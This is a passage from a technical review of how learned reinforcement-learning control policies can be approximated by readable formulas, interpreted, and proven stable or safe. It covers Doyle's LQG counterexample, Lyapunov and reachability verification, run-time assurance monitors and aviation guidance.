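In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) used this approach to copy trained policies. They simulated runs with a learned model of the plant, added random noise to visit states near those runs, and recorded the network's average action in each state. They then fitted many polynomials to different samples of the data and took the median of each coefficient.

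On cartpole swing-up, a cubic polynomial with at most 55 coefficients performed about as well as a network with 4,674 parameters. The polynomial's actions were smoother, and it outperformed the network when the network had overfitted to one trajectory. A swimming robot's policy was also easy to approximate.

The method did worse on a cylinder in a fluid flow, where the controller rotates the cylinder to reduce drag. The network reduced drag by 8.7%, but the polynomial achieved only 3.7%. The network had learned to switch between full rotation one way and full rotation the other, with a very thin region in between. A polynomial cannot change so abruptly. For a switch from −1 to 1 at x = 0, the best cubic over the range from −1 to 1 is

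2.81x − 2.19x³

The formula explains 86% of the variance, but at x = 0.1 it gives an action of 0.28 instead of 1. The switching policies in the turbulent channel would be hard to fit for the same reason, although a single "if" rule could express a switch exactly.

Zolman and colleagues traced the failure further by measuring how much the fitted cubic polynomials disagreed in each state. With the polynomial in control, the flow soon reached states that the training data had covered poorly, so disagreement was high. The actions there were too small to return the flow to the network's usual cycle. High disagreement could therefore serve as a warning during operation, but its absence doesn't guarantee accuracy, because all the cubics can agree and still miss a switch.

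Large plants are a further difficulty because the number of possible terms in a polynomial grows quickly with the number of inputs. Excluding the constant, a cubic has 55 possible terms with five inputs, 164 with eight, and 47,904 with 64. In *Interpretable and Efficient Data-Driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems*, Wolf, Botteghi and colleagues (2024) address this by reducing a flow's states and the control actions to a few numbers with autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress data and then reconstruct it. SINDy then finds equations for how the compressed state changes.

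Wolf and colleagues use these equations as a fast simulator to train an agent. The equations make the plant easier to study, but the policy is still a neural network, so the method does not provide a readable controller. The compressed variables also come from a network, and readers must work out what they mean physically.

### Koopman models of plant and policy together

A different approach is to describe the behaviour that the policy produces when it controls the plant. Koopman models do this with linear equations, even for a nonlinear system, by adding functions of the state as extra variables. Consider

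x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + x₁(t)² + u(t)

The square makes the system nonlinear. But if we add a third variable, z = x₁², then z(t+1) = 0.81z(t), and all three equations are linear. Most systems have no exact linear version with finitely many variables, so researchers fit an approximation, z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B·u(t), where z now lists all the original and added variables.

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, Redman (2026) fitted such models to agents on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land between two flags. The extra variables were the state at four or five earlier time steps. He trained agents with PPO and a simpler actor-critic method, A2C, and checked the results on 25 independently trained agents. At several points in training, he recorded 100 new runs per agent and refitted the model.

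He tracked the size of the largest eigenvalue of A and the rank of the controllability matrix. The eigenvalue's size determines how fast the dominant pattern fades or grows. At 0.99 the pattern halves in about 69 steps, and at 1.01 it doubles in about 70. The rank is the number of independent directions in the enlarged state that the actions can influence.

On CartPole, the PPO agents earned more reward than the A2C agents and had largest eigenvalues closer to 1. The A2C agents' reward barely changed over the first 1,000 epochs, but late in that period their largest eigenvalue fell and their controllability rank rose. Redman took this as a sign of hidden progress and trained them for another 1,000 epochs. Their reward had risen substantially by epoch 1,600. Redman made the prediction before seeing the result, which makes it more convincing than a pattern found afterwards, but it was tested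 with only one algorithm on one task. A fairer test would compare agents whose eigenvalues were improving with agents whose were not.

The meaning of an eigenvalue also depends on the task. Smaller eigenvalues accompanied better performance on both LunarLander and Acrobot. Redman interprets them as greater stability on LunarLander, but on Acrobot as less stable, transient motion, which the agent needs to throw its free end upwards. Someone who did not already know what good behaviour looked like could not use the eigenvalue to tell the two cases apart.

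The closed-loop problem that affects PID regression also arises here, so A and B may not be separately identifiable. If the plant is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) and the policy is u(t) = −0.4x(t), the recorded data also fit x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + 0.5u(t) perfectly. A's eigenvalue is 0.9 in the first model and 0.7 in the second. Random variation in the actions helps to distinguish the two models, but the amount of variation may change during training. The fitted A can therefore change even though the plant is fixed and even if the control law stays the same.

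Redman's tests cover only tasks with a few discrete actions, deterministic physics and a fully visible state. The fitted models reconstructed the recorded runs accurately and are useful for comparing agents, but he did not use them to replace the networks as controllers.

### Units that steer a robot

*Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) instead examines the units inside the network. Its method, Policy Dissection, is based on the idea that the activity of a unit responsible for a movement should vary at the same frequencies as that movement. The method records every unit's activity along with quantities such as speed and turning rate, splits the recordings into short overlapping windows, and computes the strength of each frequency in each window. For each quantity, it selects the unit whose frequencies match most closely.

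As with probes, confirming a match requires an intervention, so the researchers replace the unit's output with a constant and watch how the agent moves. They choose the constant's sign from the timing of the original signals. A positive constant should increase speed if the unit's output and the speed rise and fall together, and reduce it if they are half a cycle apart.

In a driving simulator, people used these units to help agents through denser traffic than in training. A PPO agent's success rate rose from 75% to 95%, and its average number of collisions fell from 3.37 to 0.05. People pressed keys on an average of only 2.55 steps per episode, compared with 30.58 when they took full control of the steering and throttle. The results show that the units can steer the car, but because they combine human judgement with the agent's skill, they don't show that the agent would drive safely alone.

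The researchers also attached a PID controller to a unit linked to turning in a four-legged robot's network. The controller read the heading error and set the unit's output. This controlled the robot's heading about as precisely as sending turning commands through the network's normal input. It worked because the unit had a fairly predictable effect on the robot's motion.

The method always selects a unit for each quantity, even if many units jointly control that quantity, so the overwriting test is essential. Li and colleagues tested the method only on continuous control with numerical inputs, and they give no safety guarantee. Knowing which unit affects turning also does not tell us when the network will make the agent turn.

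### Policies whose actions reveal their state

Designers can also make a policy easier to monitor by changing its reward. In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) trained an agent to keep a small simulated aircraft near a target by choosing its bank angle. An outside observer sees only the steering commands and has to infer the aircraft's position and velocity.

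The observer uses an unscented Kalman filter. It predicts the aircraft's motion, runs a copy of the policy on the predicted state, and corrects the estimate when the actual command differs from the copy's. This fails if many states lead to the same command. When an aircraft circles the target at a constant bank angle, for instance, the policy gives the same command everywhere on the circle, so the filter can infer the circle but not the aircraft's place on it.

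The researchers therefore added a reward for accurate estimates. They compared the resulting policy with one trained only on the task, testing each in 14,500 simulated flights. With the task-only policy, the filter lost track of the aircraft in 32% of flights. Even excluding those flights, the task-only policy's median position error was 3.85 metres, while the new policy's was 1.29 metres over all its flights. The new policy's task reward was only about 1% lower.

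The new policy still flew roughly in a circle, but with its centre slightly to one side of the target. No single command was enough to determine the whole state, but about 50 seconds of commands, or two orbits, were enough in the example that Enriquez Fernandez and Bird analysed. The filter was overconfident. In an example flight, its position estimates were within one standard deviation of the truth only about a third of the time, compared with about 68% for a well-calibrated Gaussian estimate.

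The filter also needs an accurate model of the aircraft and a copy of the policy network. An observer can use the filter to estimate where the aircraft is, but still needs the network to predict what the aircraft will do next.

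## What can be guaranteed about a learned controller, and does resemblance help?

The guarantees of a classical design such as LQR or PID apply to a network that behaves like it only if the design has those guarantees and someone can bound the difference between the two controllers at every state the plant may reach. LQG, for example, has no guaranteed stability margins, and for most networks the difference is hard to bound. Engineers can also prove stability or safety for the network directly, or put a monitor around it, whether or not the network resembles a classical controller.

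### Stability margins and Doyle's example

A stability margin measures how wrong the plant model can be before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin covers errors in how strongly the plant responds to an action, and the phase margin covers extra lag.

In continuous time, LQR has guaranteed stability margins on every plant. With a single actuator, the loop stays stable as long as the plant responds with more than half the expected strength, and it tolerates 60 degrees of extra phase lag. Controllers that act at discrete intervals lack this guarantee. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives an unstable two-variable plant on which discrete-time LQR fails if the plant's gain rises by a fraction 2√σ, where σ is the weight on control effort. With σ = 0.0001, a 2% rise is enough.

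LQG has no guaranteed margins even in continuous time. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, proved this with a counterexample, and the paper's whole abstract reads "There are none." The plant has two variables, and the controller measures only the first:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w, x₂′ = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v

Each prime means a rate of change. The process noise w has intensity W, the sensor noise v has intensity 1, and the running cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². LQR multiplies both estimated variables by 2 + √(4 + q), and the Kalman filter corrects both by 2 + √(4 + W) times the prediction error. If q and W are both 60, all these gains are 10.

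Now suppose that the plant responds m times as strongly as the controller's model predicts. *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works out the polynomial whose roots decide whether the loop is stable. With both gains at 10, it is

s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + (16 + 200(m − 1))s + 1 − 100(m − 1)

The loop is stable only if every root has a negative real part, which requires every coefficient to be positive. At m = 1 the polynomial is (s² + 8s + 1)², and the loop is stable. The last coefficient becomes negative once m exceeds 1.01, so a rise of just over 1% in the plant's gain destabilises the loop. Checking the roots shows that a fall of slightly more than 7% also destabilises it.

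If sensors measured both variables, LQR with the same gains would tolerate any m above 0.2. Changing the weights in the LQG design doesn't help much. The upper limit on m is 1 plus the reciprocal of the product of the two gains, and neither gain can be below 4, so the loop never tolerates a rise in m of more than 6.25%.

Other controllers for this plant tolerate a wider range of m. A PID controller tuned with the standard SIMC formula for a fast response tolerates any m above about a third, although it allows only about 0.08 seconds of delay. LQG can also do much better if the designer changes the noise model. With q set to 1 and an assumed disturbance of intensity one million entering only the second equation, where the control acts, the loop stays stable for m between about 0.52 and 6.05. This technique, called adding fictitious noise, makes the filter give more weight to its measurements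 and less to its model, but some performance is lost under the real noise.

An agent that perfectly rediscovered LQG on Doyle's plant would have the same 1% margin. An agent whose actions were all 2% larger than LQG's would make the loop unstable, because a 2% error in the controller has the same effect as a 2% error in the plant.

If the training simulator varied the plant's gain by 10%, LQG would be unstable in some of the runs. An agent that trained well should therefore learn a different controller, so a failure to match LQG on this plant would be a good sign.

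### Learning a fragile controller from data

Lee and colleagues show that fragile plants can also be expensive to learn. In their setting, an algorithm receives N recorded runs of a linear plant with an unknown parameter and returns a linear controller. Once N is large enough, the controller's expected cost, on the worst plant close to the one in question, exceeds the optimum by at least

H/(4·N·F)

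H measures how steeply the cost rises when the design uses a slightly wrong parameter, and F, the Fisher information, measures how much information one run provides about that parameter. The bound applies to every algorithm of this kind, including those that feed a window of past readings to the policy. The classical method of estimating the parameter and then designing an LQG controller for the estimate has an excess cost of H/(2·N·F) when N is large, so no algorithm of this kind can improve on it by more than a factor of two in this sense.

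One example is a discrete-time plant related to Doyle's, with an unknown gain and with the sensor-noise variance and effort weight both equal to σ. As σ shrinks, H grows like 2048/σ^(3/2), while F and the optimal cost approach constants. Cutting σ by a factor of 100 multiplies the data needed for a given excess cost by 1,000. A better sensor makes learning harder here because the optimal controller responds more aggressively to its measurements, bringing the loop close to instability. In a variant that is stable without control, H grows at the same rate, but the coefficient is 2.53 instead of 2048.

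Lee and colleagues call the first example contrived, though they expect similar trouble in plants that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others. The bound also matters less for an agent that trains in a simulator, where data is easy to generate. The problem is then errors in the simulator rather than a lack of data. If the simulator's gain is wrong by ε, the excess cost on the real plant grows in proportion to ε²·H, and more simulation does not reduce it.

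### When resemblance does transfer a guarantee

A close match to a controller with a comfortable margin is worth more. Take the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), which is unstable without control, and the classical law u = −0.9x, which multiplies the state by 0.3 at every step. Suppose that a learned policy differs from this law by at most ε|x|. Then

|x(t+1)| ≤ (0.3 + ε)·|x(t)|

and the loop is stable if ε is below 0.7. The policy could differ from the classical law by more than three quarters of the classical action and still be safe. The small-gain theorem extends this reasoning to loops with many variables and with memory. It guarantees stability if the error's size relative to its input, multiplied by the most that the classical loop amplifies such errors, is below 1. In this example the classical loop can amplify a persistent error by 1/0.7, which again gives a limit of 0.7. Doyle's loop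 amplifies some errors a hundredfold or more, so there the permitted error is below 1%.

The bound ε|x| requires the policy to output exactly zero at the target, which few networks do unless designed to. A constant bound is more realistic. If the policy is always within 0.07 of the classical action, then |x(t+1)| ≤ 0.3|x(t)| + 0.07, which guarantees only that the state ends up within 0.07/0.7 = 0.1 of the target. Within that distance, it may settle at an offset or keep oscillating.

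Either bound must hold over the plant's whole operating region. For example, a learned policy might equal −0.9x but with its output limited to 0.5 in size. It matches the classical law exactly up to |x| = 0.56, and its error stays below 0.7|x| up to |x| = 2.5. Beyond that, even the maximum output cannot stop the state from growing, and tests near the target would not reveal this.

Sampling alone cannot prove a bound on the error, because the network may behave differently between the samples. Suppose an engineer compares the two controllers at 1,001 evenly spaced states from −1 to 1 and finds no error above 0.05. Every state in that range is within 0.001 of a sample, so if the slope of the difference never exceeds 20 in magnitude, the error can grow by at most 0.02 between samples and never exceeds 0.07. Such a limit on the slope is easy to derive from a short formula of the kind described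 in the previous section.

More variables make the grid impractical. With 12 state variables, ten samples per variable gives a trillion states, and they would still be too far apart to be useful. Verification programs therefore bound a function over whole boxes of states and divide only the boxes where the bound is too loose, a method called branch and bound. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tightens the bound on each box by using limits on the network's first and second derivatives. This takes longer per box but needs far fewer boxes.

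### Proving stability directly

The usual proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, which Vernade and colleagues compare to a measure of distance or energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the controller is running. If it strictly decreases whenever the state is not at the target, the state converges to the target. In the scalar example, x² is such a function, since each step multiplies it by at most (0.3 + ε)².

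Resemblance can help here, because LQR's cost-to-go, the stability certificate from the first section, is a Lyapunov function for the LQR loop. Someone verifying a network that behaves like LQR near the target can try that function first. There is no general recipe for finding a Lyapunov function for other nonlinear loops, so researchers often train a second neural network as a candidate and then check it.

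*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) does this with a network whose units pass positive signals and block negative ones. The function this network computes is made of flat pieces. Each piece has its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove that the function is positive. The slope is constant on each piece, so only the plant and its controller can be nonlinear, and branch and bound can check that the function decreases. Whenever a piece fails, the program adds the failing state to the training data and trains the function again. One early candidate with eight units had sixteen pieces, and ten of them failed.

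The program proved stability for a pendulum with a small network controller in 11 seconds. A two-link robot arm, with four state variables and a controller of four layers of 64 units, took 53 minutes. Most of that time went into finding the function, since checking a finished one for the arm takes less than two and a half minutes. The proof covers joint angles of up to 22.5 degrees from the arm's resting position. The program also handled an epidemic model with ten variables and no network controller in 77 seconds.

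Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a Lyapunov function of this form is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but every known method for showing that none exists can take exponentially long in the worst case. Faster software will therefore make larger problems feasible to check, but the worst case will still take exponential time with these methods.

The proofs also apply only to the plant model. A stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a neural network trained to approximate them. Extending a proof from that network to the real machine still requires a bound on how far the approximation is from the machine's behavior.

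### Following sets of states

Reachability analysis can give a more limited guarantee. It starts from a set of possible initial states and, for each later time, computes a set that contains every state the loop can reach. If these sets avoid the unsafe region and end inside the goal, the controller is safe for those initial states and that length of time.

The difficulty is keeping the sets small. For the scalar plant with u = −0.9x and a starting state between 0.9 and 1.1, the true next state lies between 0.27 and 0.33. A program that bounds the plant and the controller separately puts 1.2x between 1.08 and 1.32 and u between −0.99 and −0.81, which places the next state only between 0.09 and 0.51. The bound is loose because separate intervals don't capture that a larger x comes with a stronger correction. The interval's width grows by a factor of 2.1 at every step and exceeds 300 after ten,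 although the real loop has settled by then.

Bound propagation avoids much of this loss by enclosing the network between two linear functions of the state. If the program shows that the action is within 0.02 of −0.9x, the next state must lie between 0.3x − 0.02 and 0.3x + 0.02, which here is between 0.25 and 0.35. These bounds are sound but incomplete, meaning that a proof is valid but a failed proof does not show that the controller is unsafe. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) explains that mixed-integer programming can in principle give an exact answer but often takes too much computation.

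An annual competition gives a fair picture of what such programs can do. The table shows results for CORA, a program from the Technical University of Munich, taken from *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026).

| Plant | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 5 seconds | 12 | 3 of 64 units | Proved in 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 units | Proved in 412 s |
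| Same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 2 of 64 units | Proved in 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 seconds | 4 | 2 of 256 units | No proof after 95 s |

The quadrotor result, which looks the most impressive, assumes that all angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero, so only six of the twelve variables are uncertain at first. Similarly, CORA proved that the cart-pole controller balances the pole only after CORA's developers shrank the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original size, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. CORA also found controllers with real faults, including one for an airplane that violates its specification.

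Simulated runs of the docking controller looked stable, but the computed sets grew without limit, as in the interval example. The docking controller came from reinforcement learning, whereas several that CORA verified imitate engineered controllers. This is at most a weak hint that resemblance makes proofs easier, because the docking task also has a larger network and starting positions that span 36 metres in each direction. The obstacle-avoiding robot allows a cleaner comparison, because both of its controllers came from reinforcement learning and are the same size. Training on sets of states instead of single states made the proof about 180 times as fast.

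In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested their own program, CLIPPER, on discrete-time versions of the 2025 competition's tasks. It solved 10 of 12 instances, more than any other program they tried, but no program solved the discrete-time quadrotor or docking task. Their results also show that the choice of plant model can change whether a specification holds. Three specifications, one for a pendulum and two for a cart with a rotating weight, fail under explicit Euler steps, although CORA proved all three for the continuous-time plant.

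### Policies with memory or many inputs

All the controllers in that competition are feed-forward networks. A recurrent policy adds its memory units to the state, so a verifier must track 28 variables for a drone with 12 variables and a policy with 16 memory units. The network can be unrolled by treating each time step as another layer, but unrolling a 64-unit network over 50 steps produces 3,200 units.

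*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact reachable sets without unrolling. Each unit that could be either on or off adds a binary variable to the description of the set. The method can cap the number of these variables by approximating the remaining units. The plant is itself a recurrent network, so the guarantee is again about an approximation of the real plant.

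A program that bounds each hidden number separately also raises false alarms, because it includes combinations that no real history could produce (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026, *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Finding exactly what share of the real combinations leads to a forbidden action is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting every solution of a difficult puzzle.

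Instead, they estimate the share by running the policy, training a classifier to recognise hidden states that can occur, and sampling from those states. By a standard statistical bound, about 38,000 independent samples are enough to estimate a share to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. The resulting failure rate applies to the kinds of history that occurred in training, so it can't rule out a rare failure.

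Exact resemblance would help most for policies with memory. An LQG controller also has memory, but it is linear, so an engineer can check whether it stabilises a linear plant by finding the roots of one polynomial, as in Doyle's example. This takes very little computation even with hundreds of variables. The check doesn't apply to a network that only approximates LQG, so the engineer then needs a bound on how much the network's output can differ from the LQG controller's over every possible sequence of readings.

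Network size is a separate obstacle. Yarbrough and colleagues counted the flat pieces in two reinforcement-learning networks with eight inputs each. The network with two layers of 64 units had 734 pieces, and the one with two layers of 256 had 6.4 million, which took their program 16 minutes just to list. The tokamak policy described earlier takes input from 92 sensors, and nothing in this work suggests that similar proofs are close for a policy of that kind.

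### Run-time assurance

Engineers who cannot verify a network can still limit its actions. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks each action before the plant receives it, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the learned one brings the plant too close to a safety boundary.

The scalar plant shows how this works. Suppose that actions cannot exceed 0.5 in size and that the state must stay within 2 of the target. The backup controller is −0.9x, cut off at the action limit. From x = 2 it moves the state to 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9, and from every other permitted state it also stays inside the boundary. At each step the monitor does the following:

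1. It predicts the next state, 1.2x + u, for the action that the network proposes.
2. If the prediction is within 2 of the target, it passes the action on.
3. Otherwise it discards the action and uses the backup's.

At x = 1.8, for example, a proposed action of −0.1 would lead to 2.06, so the monitor substitutes −0.5 and the state moves to 1.66. The state can never leave the permitted range, whatever action the network proposes. The proof does not depend on the network, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. This is useful when training runs differ as much as they did in the previous examples.

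Disturbances use up part of the backup's authority. If a gust can shift the state by 0.1 per step, the monitor must reject predictions beyond 1.9, and the backup can only just hold the boundary at 2. With gusts of 0.2, the backup could not hold a boundary beyond 1.5. Errors in the monitor's measurements have a similar effect, so an LQG backup would need the same margin tests as any other LQG controller.

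The guarantee covers safety, not performance. A poor network would leave the backup in control most of the time. A network that resembles the backup would probably cause fewer and smoother handovers, but the safety proof does not depend on that resemblance. The method also needs a backup that works wherever the monitor may switch to it. The water-tank experiment had one, a PID controller with gains known to be safe. A drone racing at full thrust may have no spare thrust for a backup to use.

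### What aviation regulators ask for

Testing alone cannot show that a controller meets the strictest aviation requirements. For large passenger aircraft, the accepted target for catastrophic failures is less than about one per billion flight hours. If a component runs for N hours without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/N per hour, so showing that it meets the target would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or over 300,000 years.

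The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not fully autonomous ones. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, show that the training data cover them, and test how well the trained model generalises and how stable its outputs are. Developers should also be able to explain the outputs to the people who rely on them. If they cannot explain or verify the component well enough, they should add safeguards, such as a monitor with a conventional backup. The agency proposed more formal specifications for consultation in November 2025.

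The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes components that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in flight. A policy with frozen weights belongs to the first group, which is easier to assure. The roadmap favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is lower. ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for run-time assurance on aircraft. Neither document requires a learned controller to resemble a classical one.

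### Does trust require a readable controller?

One view is that engineers should not rely on a controller they cannot read. A proof covers only the properties somebody wrote down, for the plant somebody modelled. The three specifications that hold in continuous time but fail in discrete steps show how narrow a proof can be. An engineer who can read the control law can consider conditions outside the specification. The engineer can also retune the law when a motor or sensor changes, whereas a network would need new training and usually a new proof.

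The opposing view is that reading a controller's formula is a poor substitute for checking how it behaves. Doyle's controller is very easy to read, with every gain equal to 10, yet nothing in its form suggests that a 1% error will destabilise it. The pendulum formula in the previous section was also readable, but showing that it could oscillate forever required a computer-assisted proof. On this view, engineers should measure the margins of any controller, prove what they can and monitor the rest, whatever its internal form.

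The second view seems right about where guarantees come from. Every guarantee described here came from a calculation or a monitor, and a readable form helped only by making the calculation easier. It helps a great deal for linear controllers, but already helps less for networks of a few dozen units, because programs can verify some of those directly.

Even when a proof is available, a readable controller helps engineers see what else to check. If they can see that a controller has no integral action, they will know that a constant load may leave an offset. They might not think to check for this if they had only a stability proof for the unloaded plant.
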